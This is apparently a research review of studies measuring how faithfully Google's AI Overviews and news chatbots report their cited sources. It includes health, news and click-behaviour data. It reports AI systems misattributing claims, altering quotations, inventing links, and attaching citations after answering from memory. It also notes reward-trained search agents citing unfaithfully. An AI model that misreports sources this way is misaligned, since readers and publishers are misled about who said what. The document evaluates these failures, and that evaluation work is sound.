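| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | That finishing time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
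| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

"Omitted" claims, which no cited page contained, were about 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. An omitted claim can still be true. For example, AXS may well have been selling tickets, even though no cited page said so.

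Calling the example "vague" is generous to Google, because a page about last year's ceremony doesn't really support a finishing time for this year's, though it makes one a reasonable guess. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the unsupported share from 11.0% to 15.4%.

Two of the study's limitations bias its results against Google. First, Xu and colleagues didn't read pages on social media and video platforms, which made up 14.2% of the links. Of the claims they labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That is the most generous assumption possible, and it can't be quite right, because the 5,658 include more than half of the "incorrect" claims, and a Facebook post that agreed with a claim wouldn't remove the contradiction with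 another cited page.

Second, the changes to weather pages affected most of the climate category, where the pages supported only 48.2% of claims. Pages about school closings had the same problem. When Xu and colleagues excluded weather and school-closing searches, the pages supported between 85.9% and 94.8% of claims in 18 of the 19 categories.

The checker's known mistakes favoured Google, although the 11.0% figure could be too high or too low. It is still a sensible central estimate for this kind of search.

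These results depend on the kinds of searches in the sample, though. Sports made up 51% of it. Thousands of pages cover a big match, so an overview of one has plenty of good text to draw on. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews. The sample also leaves out obscure questions that few people ask on any given day, for which good pages are harder to find.

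#### Good sources and faithful claims

Xu and colleagues scored the cited sites from 0 to 1 with a credibility index that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. Pages cited in overviews averaged 0.73, higher than the 0.61 average for all the links on the first page of results, but half of those links went to social media and video platforms. The overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top result for the same search (0.74 versus 0.78).

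Overviews also often cite sources that the user wouldn't otherwise have found. Nearly 30% of the sites they cited didn't appear on the first page of results.

The credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims. This makes sense if most errors arise when the model writes the answer, because a model can misreport a Reuters article as easily as a blog post. It also means Google can't fix unfaithful overviews just by retrieving more credible pages.

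### The Oumi analysis

*The New York Times* commissioned a different test from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of difficult factual questions with known answers. One model checked whether each overview gave the right answer, and another, HallOumi++, checked whether the links supported everything in it.

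Oumi ran the 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. But The Decoder also reported that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

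Those two percentages are actually shares of all the overviews compared, including the wrong ones. Webb gives the breakdown for the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct answer, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

As a share of correct answers, the increase was from 42% (37 of 89) to 60% (56 of 94), so the mistake makes the problem look slightly smaller than it was. Among the 1,609 second-round overviews whose links Oumi could check, the figure was 57% of correct answers. The *Times* was therefore right that more than half of the accurate responses had inadequate links, a statement that beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* quotes.

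The size of the increase is much less certain. With only 158 overviews, the measured rise of 19 points is compatible with a true rise of about 8 to 30. The cause is also unclear. Webb suggests that models trained to reason may make more unsupported claims. But a model that has learned more facts can also add more correct details from memory, which would improve accuracy while worsening support. Longer answers could also worsen support, since they contain more claims.

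#### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes". One objection was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Google prefers a version checked by its own researchers, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other, but that compares models rather than overviews. A better test would be for Oumi to recalculate its results for the checked questions alone, which would require no new searches because those questions come from SimpleQA.

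Errors in the benchmark could make the 9% error rate too high, because a correct overview would count as wrong if the official answer was wrong. They matter much less for the links, because a checker doesn't need the official answer to judge whether a page supports a claim.

Google also objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for. This seems right. The Decoder points out that the benchmark includes only questions that at least one AI model failed during screening, so it ought to produce more errors than ordinary searches do.

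That undermines the most alarming number in the *Times*'s coverage, "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this calculation assumes that every search gets an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If overviews appeared for 13.7% of searches, as in the Washington University sample, the same error rate would still give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. Easier questions would lower the number further.

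### Health questions

Google says it sets a higher standard for searches about health and money, where mistakes can do the most damage, and that many of these overviews will tell people when to seek expert advice. But *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of baby-care and pregnancy searches in which the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

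Their own audit, at Northwestern University, is the most recent of these tests and the most detailed on health. Over three days in September 2026, they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search.

Agnoli and colleagues found no cited sources in 9.4% of the overviews, though some of these may have linked only to videos, which the study excluded. The share without sources was 6.4% for low-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk ones, the opposite of what a higher standard for high-risk questions should produce. The gap was smaller in a repeat of the analysis with shorter questions, where the shares were 4.3% for low-risk questions and 7.5% for high-risk ones.

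They then used the public version of HallOumi to compare each paragraph or bullet point with the pages linked to it. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score as supported by those pages. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

HallOumi was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders found 67 supported, and HallOumi passed only 51 of those (76.1%). It also wrongly passed 3 of the 33 that the coders found unsupported (9.1%). If s is the true share of supported statements, then

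s × 0.761 + (1 − s) × 0.091 = 0.471

which gives s = 0.567, or 56.7%. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere between about 45% and 69%. On top of this, 20.8% of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no link at all.

#### Marks from physicians

Physicians wrote HealthBench's marking schemes, which award points for what a good answer should include and deduct points for dangerous or misleading content. GPT-4.1 did the marking and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

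The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, mostly because they left material out. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, and omissions accounted for 89% of the points lost on accuracy. The physicians had written their scoring schemes for chatbot answers, which tend to be somewhat longer than overviews. In emergencies, 94.9% of overviews told people to get care with appropriate urgency.

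For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific wrong or potentially harmful claim to avoid. One was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview made at least one such claim in 22.2% of cases, and 93.4% of the overviews that did so still passed a general check for factual errors.

The share of an overview's statements that its links supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with its marks for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4%, and those with sources scored 39.2%.

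Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The pages may be out of date, Gemini may answer mostly from memory, or the system may write an answer and then look for links. Errors by the two automatic judges would also hide a weak relationship, although HallOumi's errors can't explain why the overviews without sources did just as well. Giving the same questions to the same Gemini model with search off would help settle this. If its answers scored as well as the overviews, the retrieved pages would contribute very little.

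### Why the rates differ

The three studies found very different shares of supported claims, and each could still be right about what it measured.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending topics, half of them sport | Hard factual questions | Long health questions |
| Collected | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Unit checked | Single facts | Claims, about three per overview | Paragraphs or bullet points |
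| Text used for checking | All of every page the overview cites | Only the passages the links point to | All of the pages linked to that statement |
| Supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1% (56.7% corrected) |

As the table shows, the studies checked claims against different text, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Suppose an overview says that a museum opened in 1986 and links to a passage about the museum's founder. If the same page gives the opening year three paragraphs later, Oumi would count the claim as unsupported, but the other two studies would count it as supported. If the year appears only on a page cited elsewhere in the overview, only Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. As Webb acknowledges, Oumi couldn't know which text Gemini had received, so Oumi's method may have missed passages that the model used.

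The questions also differed. It is easier to find pages that support a claim about last night's match than one about an obscure award or a complicated combination of symptoms. Agnoli and colleagues found that support fell from 52.2% for their simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. This drop is small, so complexity alone is unlikely to explain the gap with the Washington University figures.

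The model version doesn't explain why Oumi's figure was so much lower than Xu and colleagues'. Gemini 3 had become the default for overviews worldwide by late January 2026, according to The AI Track's *AI Mode in Google Search and AI Overviews Receive Gemini 3 Upgrades*, before Oumi or Xu and colleagues collected the overviews in the table. The health audit is harder to compare because in May Google announced changes to how overviews show links, described in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026). Someone could separate the effects by running one checker, with one rule about which text counts, on the overviews from all three studies. Both university teams have published their data.

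The two university studies also appear to disagree about sources, mostly because they made different comparisons. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited slightly less trustworthy pages than the top five ordinary results. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, while WebMD supplied 1.4% and 2.0%. Agnoli and colleagues contrast this with Xu and colleagues' finding that overviews use more credible sites, but that finding compared overviews with the whole first page of results. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five, the ordinary results scored very slightly higher (0.740 to 0.734).

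### Faithful to a false page

An overview can be wrong because it misreports an accurate page or because it faithfully repeats a page's errors. The Decoder describes examples of both that the *Times* found.

In two cases, Google found a suitable source but its overview misreported it. For a question about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right website, which listed Ma as a member, but the overview stated that there was no record of an induction. For a question about which river lies to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, the overview linked to a suitable tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

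A Google overview said that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. It cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with one another, so Xu and colleagues would label the claim "ambiguous". If all three pages had said 1987, the researchers would have labelled it "clear", and the error would have counted in Google's favour.

The audit was meant to measure faithfulness, so its 11.0% leaves out every error that an overview copied accurately from its source. Oumi's accuracy test catches those errors but doesn't separate them from distortions. In overviews with a wrong answer, the links supported about half of the claims. This only hints that some errors came from the sources, because the supported claims may have been side details rather than the wrong answer itself.

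Nobody seems to have published the share of wrong overviews that accurately repeat an error from their source. About 137 of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi assessed in its second round gave the wrong answer, so one person could read the linked passages in a few days and count how many contain the same mistake as the overview.

Overviews that misreport a source need a different fix from those that repeat a source's false claims. A checker that compares each sentence with its source could have caught the mistake about Yo-Yo Ma, but it would miss a false date that appears on the cited page. To avoid repeating false claims, Google has to choose better pages, notice when pages disagree, or show no overview. Google says it has improved its systems to keep out satire and misleading content and to show fewer overviews where good information is scarce.

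Avoiding certain sites would help only a little. Facebook was the second most common source in Oumi's test, but it appeared in 5% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones, so a Facebook link is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

Pages can also mislead without containing any false statements. Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" Each question is likely to retrieve pages that share its assumption. Both answers could be completely faithful to their sources, but someone who asked only the first question might not learn the reasons against keeping an iguana.

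## News assistants and misattributed claims

Google's system may write some sentences of an overview before finding links for them. News assistants may do the same, and they also name publishers in the text, with phrases like "according to the BBC". The wrong publisher can therefore appear in the text, the link or both.

Public broadcasters have collected the best examples. In 2025, their international alliance, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), worked with the BBC to test four assistants. The EBU published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and sorted the errors into types in a companion volume, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

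### How a claim gets the wrong name

An assistant can answer from what its model learned in training and then attach a link to a page that looks relevant. Researchers call this post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that such a citation can be correct if the model happens to pick a document that supports the answer. It can be wrong if the document only mentions a word from the answer.

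On 28 May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was. ChatGPT answered "Francis" and linked to a Yle page and the Wikipedia article about Yle. According to the EBU, the source ChatGPT cited contained the right answer, so the name probably came from the model's training data, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens in six small open models. Like Fouilhé and colleagues, they planted false facts, changing a detail such as a date throughout the retrieved passages. The models still gave the original detail, from memory, in 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify, depending on the model. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

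The exact rates are uncertain. When Abbas and colleagues moved the false date by only two to five years instead of 18 to 40, the rate for one model fell from 8.2% to 4.6%. The models tested are also much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, though the rate tended to rise with model size.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents they tested, which had been trained with rewards for correct answers, did no better than the model they were built from. That makes sense, since a model can earn such a reward whichever page it cites.

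Post-rationalization harms readers mainly when the model's memory is out of date, as with the pope, or when the linked page doesn't contain the claim.

#### Several pages, one name

When an AI answer draws on several pages, it can attribute one publisher's claim to another. The Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. Gemini wrote that many commentators, "including SVT", point out that Orbán is gradually dismantling liberal democracy. The link after that sentence led to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Gemini had presented SVT as a critic of Orbán, but the SVT page it cited elsewhere in the answer was a news story about his critics' protests against a Hungarian labour law.

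A model can make the same error with a single page if it leaves out who made a claim. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Leaving out "Barnes said", like leaving out "alleged", makes the broadcaster appear to vouch for something it only reported.

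#### Syndicated copies

News agencies such as AFP sell their reports to other outlets, which publish them on their own sites. If a system takes the publisher's name from the web address, it will credit the outlet instead of the agency. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" and cited articles that came almost entirely from agencies, although their bylines named both RTBF and AFP.

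#### Altered quotations

Readers take quotation marks to mean that someone said exactly those words. A model generates quoted text the same way it generates the rest of a summary, so it may substitute a synonym that would be harmless in a paraphrase but makes a quotation false.

The BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. Sharon Graham, who leads the Unite union, had complained of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" under the heading "Key Quotes". The new wording roughly keeps her meaning but makes her sound much less angry. The same answer contained two more quotations, from Unite and the city council, that the BBC couldn't find anywhere.

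Other changes do affect the meaning. In a ZDF article, the European Parliament insisted that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed this to "remain unmet", which is a judgement about Turkey rather than a statement of principle.

ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as saying "stupid trade war", a phrase he hadn't used. Trudeau had called the American tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that one word in quotation marks. Radio-Canada's evaluator thought these reports probably caused the mistake.

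#### Invented links

A model can also write a web address token by token. News sites often build addresses from a domain name, a section and words from the headline, so the model can easily produce a plausible address for an article that never existed. This can happen whenever a product lets the model write the address instead of having software copy it from the search results.

ChatGPT cited articles by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP about why people hate Tesla, and RTP's online team confirmed that the links had never existed. Gemini also gave nonexistent links to Norway's NRK in an answer about whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. NRK worried that readers who found a dead link on such a divisive subject would think it had quietly removed the article.

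### The toolkit's list of sourcing faults

The EBU toolkit lists 14 sourcing faults in five groups:

| Group | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No links at all, or none for a key claim | Copilot described the debate over Orbán's leadership without any link |
| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant, outdated, satirical, partisan or unedited pages; too many or too few links | Copilot cited a BBC page from 2006 for a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford" |
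| Sources without the claim | The page doesn't contain or support it | Perplexity wrote that the German news site Tagesschau calls Orbán's rule authoritarian, but the cited page doesn't |
| Sources that are hard to check | Paywalls, foreign-language pages, home pages, invented links | Copilot supported an English answer with a documentary in German |
| Wrong attribution | False statements that a publisher has no coverage; a publisher's name without a link to it; agency reports credited to an outlet | Perplexity told RTP that RTP had nothing on a subject it had covered |

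The list is useful because each fault needs a different fix, but most of the faults aren't misattribution. An answer with no links, for example, may be unhelpful without crediting anyone wrongly. The toolkit also lists some clear misattributions under quotations (the right words from the wrong speaker) and opinions (a view credited to the broadcaster that reported it). A "sourcing" error rate based on these categories therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that credit a publisher with something it didn't say.

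In one example listed under faulty logic, the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

### The Tow Center test

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could trace news text to its source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, describes the test. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the source article in its first three results.

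Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts but signalled doubt in only 15 answers. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the right article.

Several tools also linked to syndicated copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro did so for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler (the program that collects web pages), but ChatGPT still used one of its articles and cited a copy on Yahoo News, so the paper lost the credit.

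Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, and the researchers ran each query only once. The 60% is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary news answers named the wrong source, even at the time. It is better evidence that the tools of early 2025 would guess at a source when they couldn't find one, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more queries right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

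### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU study tested a more normal task a few months later. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All used the same 30 core questions, which came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Before each question, they added a request to use their own content, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Many broadcasters normally block AI crawlers but lifted those blocks during the test.

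The judges were 271 journalists from the same broadcasters, who didn't know which assistant had written which answer. They rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations
- sourcing
- whether it kept opinion apart from fact
- whether it added opinions that a reader might credit to the broadcaster
- whether it gave enough context for a non-expert

For each criterion, a journalist could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". The table shows the share of answers with significant issues. The EBU published the totals and the counts used to calculate the other figures.

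| Significant issues | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Accuracy, leaving out quotations | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Quotations (only answers that had any) | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

With quotations included, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%. When minor issues are also counted, 81% of answers had a problem.

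Excluding Gemini would lower the share of answers with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing issue from 31% to about 18%. Yet Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, excluding errors in quotations. Its answers were about as accurate as the others', but their sources were much harder to identify.

Gemini's 72% also combines two different problems. In 42% of its answers, Gemini didn't link to a specific page, and the study counted every such answer as a significant sourcing issue. In 54%, it named a source that it didn't link to or that the reader couldn't verify. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini introduced a list of causes with "according to CBC News", but none of its five links went to CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

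Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy or an inaccurate quotation. This figure is less well known, but it relates most closely to misreported sources.

#### 2,709 or more than 3,000

Accounts of the study differ on the number of answers. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says "more than 3,000", and the German broadcaster DW, which took part, says 3,000. The percentages are based on 2,709 answers.

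Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers. With 30 core questions and four assistants, there were 2,760 possible answers. The EBU lost 51 to refusals, technical failures and absent journalists, leaving 2,709. Journalists also rated 353 answers to questions some broadcasters added about local news, bringing the total to 3,062. The study used these extra answers mainly for examples, because the questions differed between broadcasters. The figure 3,113 is the number of questions asked.

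#### The BBC's earlier round

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. It found significant issues in 51% of answers, and almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content added factual errors, according to DW. In the BBC's part of the 2025 study, 37% of answers had significant issues.

The two rounds had 362 and 237 answers, so a fall of 14 points is too large to be due to chance alone, although the true change could be between about 6 and 22 points. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

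The comparison isn't entirely fair, but it is biased in both directions. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which should have made the free versions in the second round look worse. But the organizers of the second round had to choose questions further ahead, so it probably included fewer stories that were still changing, which are the hardest for assistants.

### How far to trust the 45%

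For accuracy, the study defined an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, which is a sensible standard. But under the rule about missing links, an answer that correctly explained why Trudeau resigned would fail if it had no links. The headline claim in the press release that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time" is too strong for answers like that. The 20% figure for accuracy is a better measure of how often the assistants got the news wrong.

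Some of the complaints also reflect public broadcasters' strict rules about impartiality. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT described "positive steps" against climate change, because "positive" is a value judgement. Spain's RTVE objected when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", because the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". Many readers would accept both wordings. But getting the pope wrong is an error by any standard, so the broadcasters' rules can explain only part of the total.

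The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 core answers, but chance alone would put most broadcasters between about 36% and 54%. The rest of the variation must come from the languages, the answers themselves or how strict the journalists were. The EBU briefed the journalists with examples and had staff check every significant issue they recorded. The checks would remove some false alarms but wouldn't catch errors the journalists had missed. The study doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

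The study also has no human baseline. If journalists had rated short explainers by their colleagues in the same way, without knowing who wrote them, some would surely have failed on context or opinion. A 14% failure rate for context would be less worrying if the human rate were 10% than if it were 1%. Broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with assistants for audiences and want more control over how vendors use their work.

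#### The questions

The core questions resemble ordinary use in that people had searched for them, and the organizers didn't choose them to be difficult. But as with Vectara's leaderboard, the average depends on the mix. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

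The request to use a particular broadcaster is less natural, since few people begin a question with "Use NPR sources where possible". It also gives the model a reason to mention NPR even if it has found nothing there. The EBU suspects that this is why Gemini so often named broadcasters without linking to them. The request was useful for studying how assistants treat broadcasters' content, but it probably made false credits more common than they are in normal use. Asking half of the questions without the request would have shown how large this effect was.

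#### The age of the models

ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time and Gemini's on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By mid-October 2025, shortly before the study came out, ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5. The answers are now a year and a half old, so the study is weak evidence of which assistant is best today. Gemini's 72% in particular may have depended on how that version of the product displayed links, which Google can change without changing the model.

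### Rival studies in 2026

The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated its study in 2026, but others have tested newer models in different ways. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search over two weeks in February, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, written from BBC articles published the same day. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

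Multiple-choice questions overstate the models' accuracy, because the right answer is among the options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Even the lower figure can't be compared with the EBU's 20% error rate, because Suzgun and colleagues scored a single fact per question, while the EBU scored whole answers.

Every question came from a BBC article, but Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Much of this may be because the BBC tells AI crawlers to stay away, and vendors that comply have to find the facts elsewhere. Citing another page that contains the same facts isn't misattribution, but it gives the BBC no credit for its reporting, and the answer will repeat any mistake the other page introduced.

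Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 71.5% of them, the model had failed to find relevant material or had found a different source with different details. Only 67 errors (4.5%), or about 0.5% of all 12,600 answers, came from attaching a fact to the wrong person, organization or place. That is encouraging, but the scoring ignored links, so an answer could be marked correct while citing an unrelated page. Models that cited sources more often weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro was right more often.

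Forum AI found worse performance when it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure, like the EBU's figures, depends heavily on how many kinds of failure are counted.

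*NewsBench* (2026) replaces the journalists with AI judges that apply standards set by experts. It scores an answer's sources by their type, from primary documents to informal posts, and by whether a state controls the outlet. This makes the ratings much easier to repeat, but the score measures the quality of the cited sources, not whether they contain the claims. It also excludes answers that cite nothing, which the EBU counted as failures. Under *NewsBench*'s rule, the 42% of Gemini's answers that had no links to specific pages could have been left out of the score instead of lowering it.

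*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' results are encouraging about accuracy, but they don't show whether the chatbots credited the right publishers.

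Assistants have an easier job when the user has already chosen the article. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, used the assistants built into three browsers to summarize 13,777 news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted only 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. A browser that summarizes the page on the screen can still add details from memory or attribute a quotation to the wrong speaker, but it has little opportunity to credit the wrong publisher.

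## What readers do with a wrong summary

Readers can easily catch many of the errors described so far by opening the source. The page that ChatGPT linked to named the right pope, and the BBC's original alerts were one tap away from the false headlines. But in most searches that bring up an overview, readers don't open anything.

### Clicking and checking

The best observational data come from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When people visited a result page with an overview, they clicked on one of its cited sources only about 1% of the time. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview. They also collected the result pages in April, so some overviews may have changed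 since the original search.

People clicked on ordinary results about half as often when there was an overview. Overviews may not be the cause, because they tend to appear for questions, and someone who wants a quick fact may click less anyway. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and wording of the search, but those are only rough measures of what a person wants.

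*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension on their computers for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed the overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest got Google's AI Mode for every search, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it.

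| | With overview | Without overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits that ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The experimental figures cover only searches that triggered an overview, including those where the extension hid it. The overviews cut clicks by 38%, or 39.8% in the paper's June revision, according to PPC Land. For searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search), so the overviews almost certainly caused the drop. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared.

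However, checking may not have fallen by 38% just because clicks did. Without an overview, people click on a result to find an answer, so most of the lost clicks were never checks. The 72% figure is more informative, because in those searches people opened no outside page and so can't have compared the overview with a full source at that point. At most 28% did, and some of those people probably just wanted more detail. But people can also check an overview without clicking, by reading the snippets below it or searching again, and many facts aren't worth checking.

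The lost clicks matter even if nobody checked anything. Someone who visited a museum's page to find the year it opened would have gotten the date from the museum itself. With an overview, the same person may read only Google's version, including any mistake the model introduced.

To test directly whether readers check overviews, researchers could plant known errors in them and record how many people find the errors. They could do this with an extension like Agarwal and Sen's, though an ethics board might object.

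Surveys suggest that more people approve of checking AI content than actually check it. *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (BBC and Ipsos, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, in which the polling company Ipsos timed the answers to identify instinctive reactions. While 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, only 38% instinctively said they would question an AI summary. Just over a third of respondents, and about half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

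### What a wrong summary does to memory

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well models summarize a simple event, and then how a wrong summary affects people who have seen the event. They used two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The clips differ mainly in the road sign, a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.

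ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times. The researchers compared the 20 summaries with a list of 19 central details and found that the summaries left out 51.6% of the details on average. Nineteen of the summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Each summary contained 7 to 21 errors. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 65% of the summaries got something central wrong and 60% included additions, such as extra vehicles. One said that the pedestrian never entered the road.

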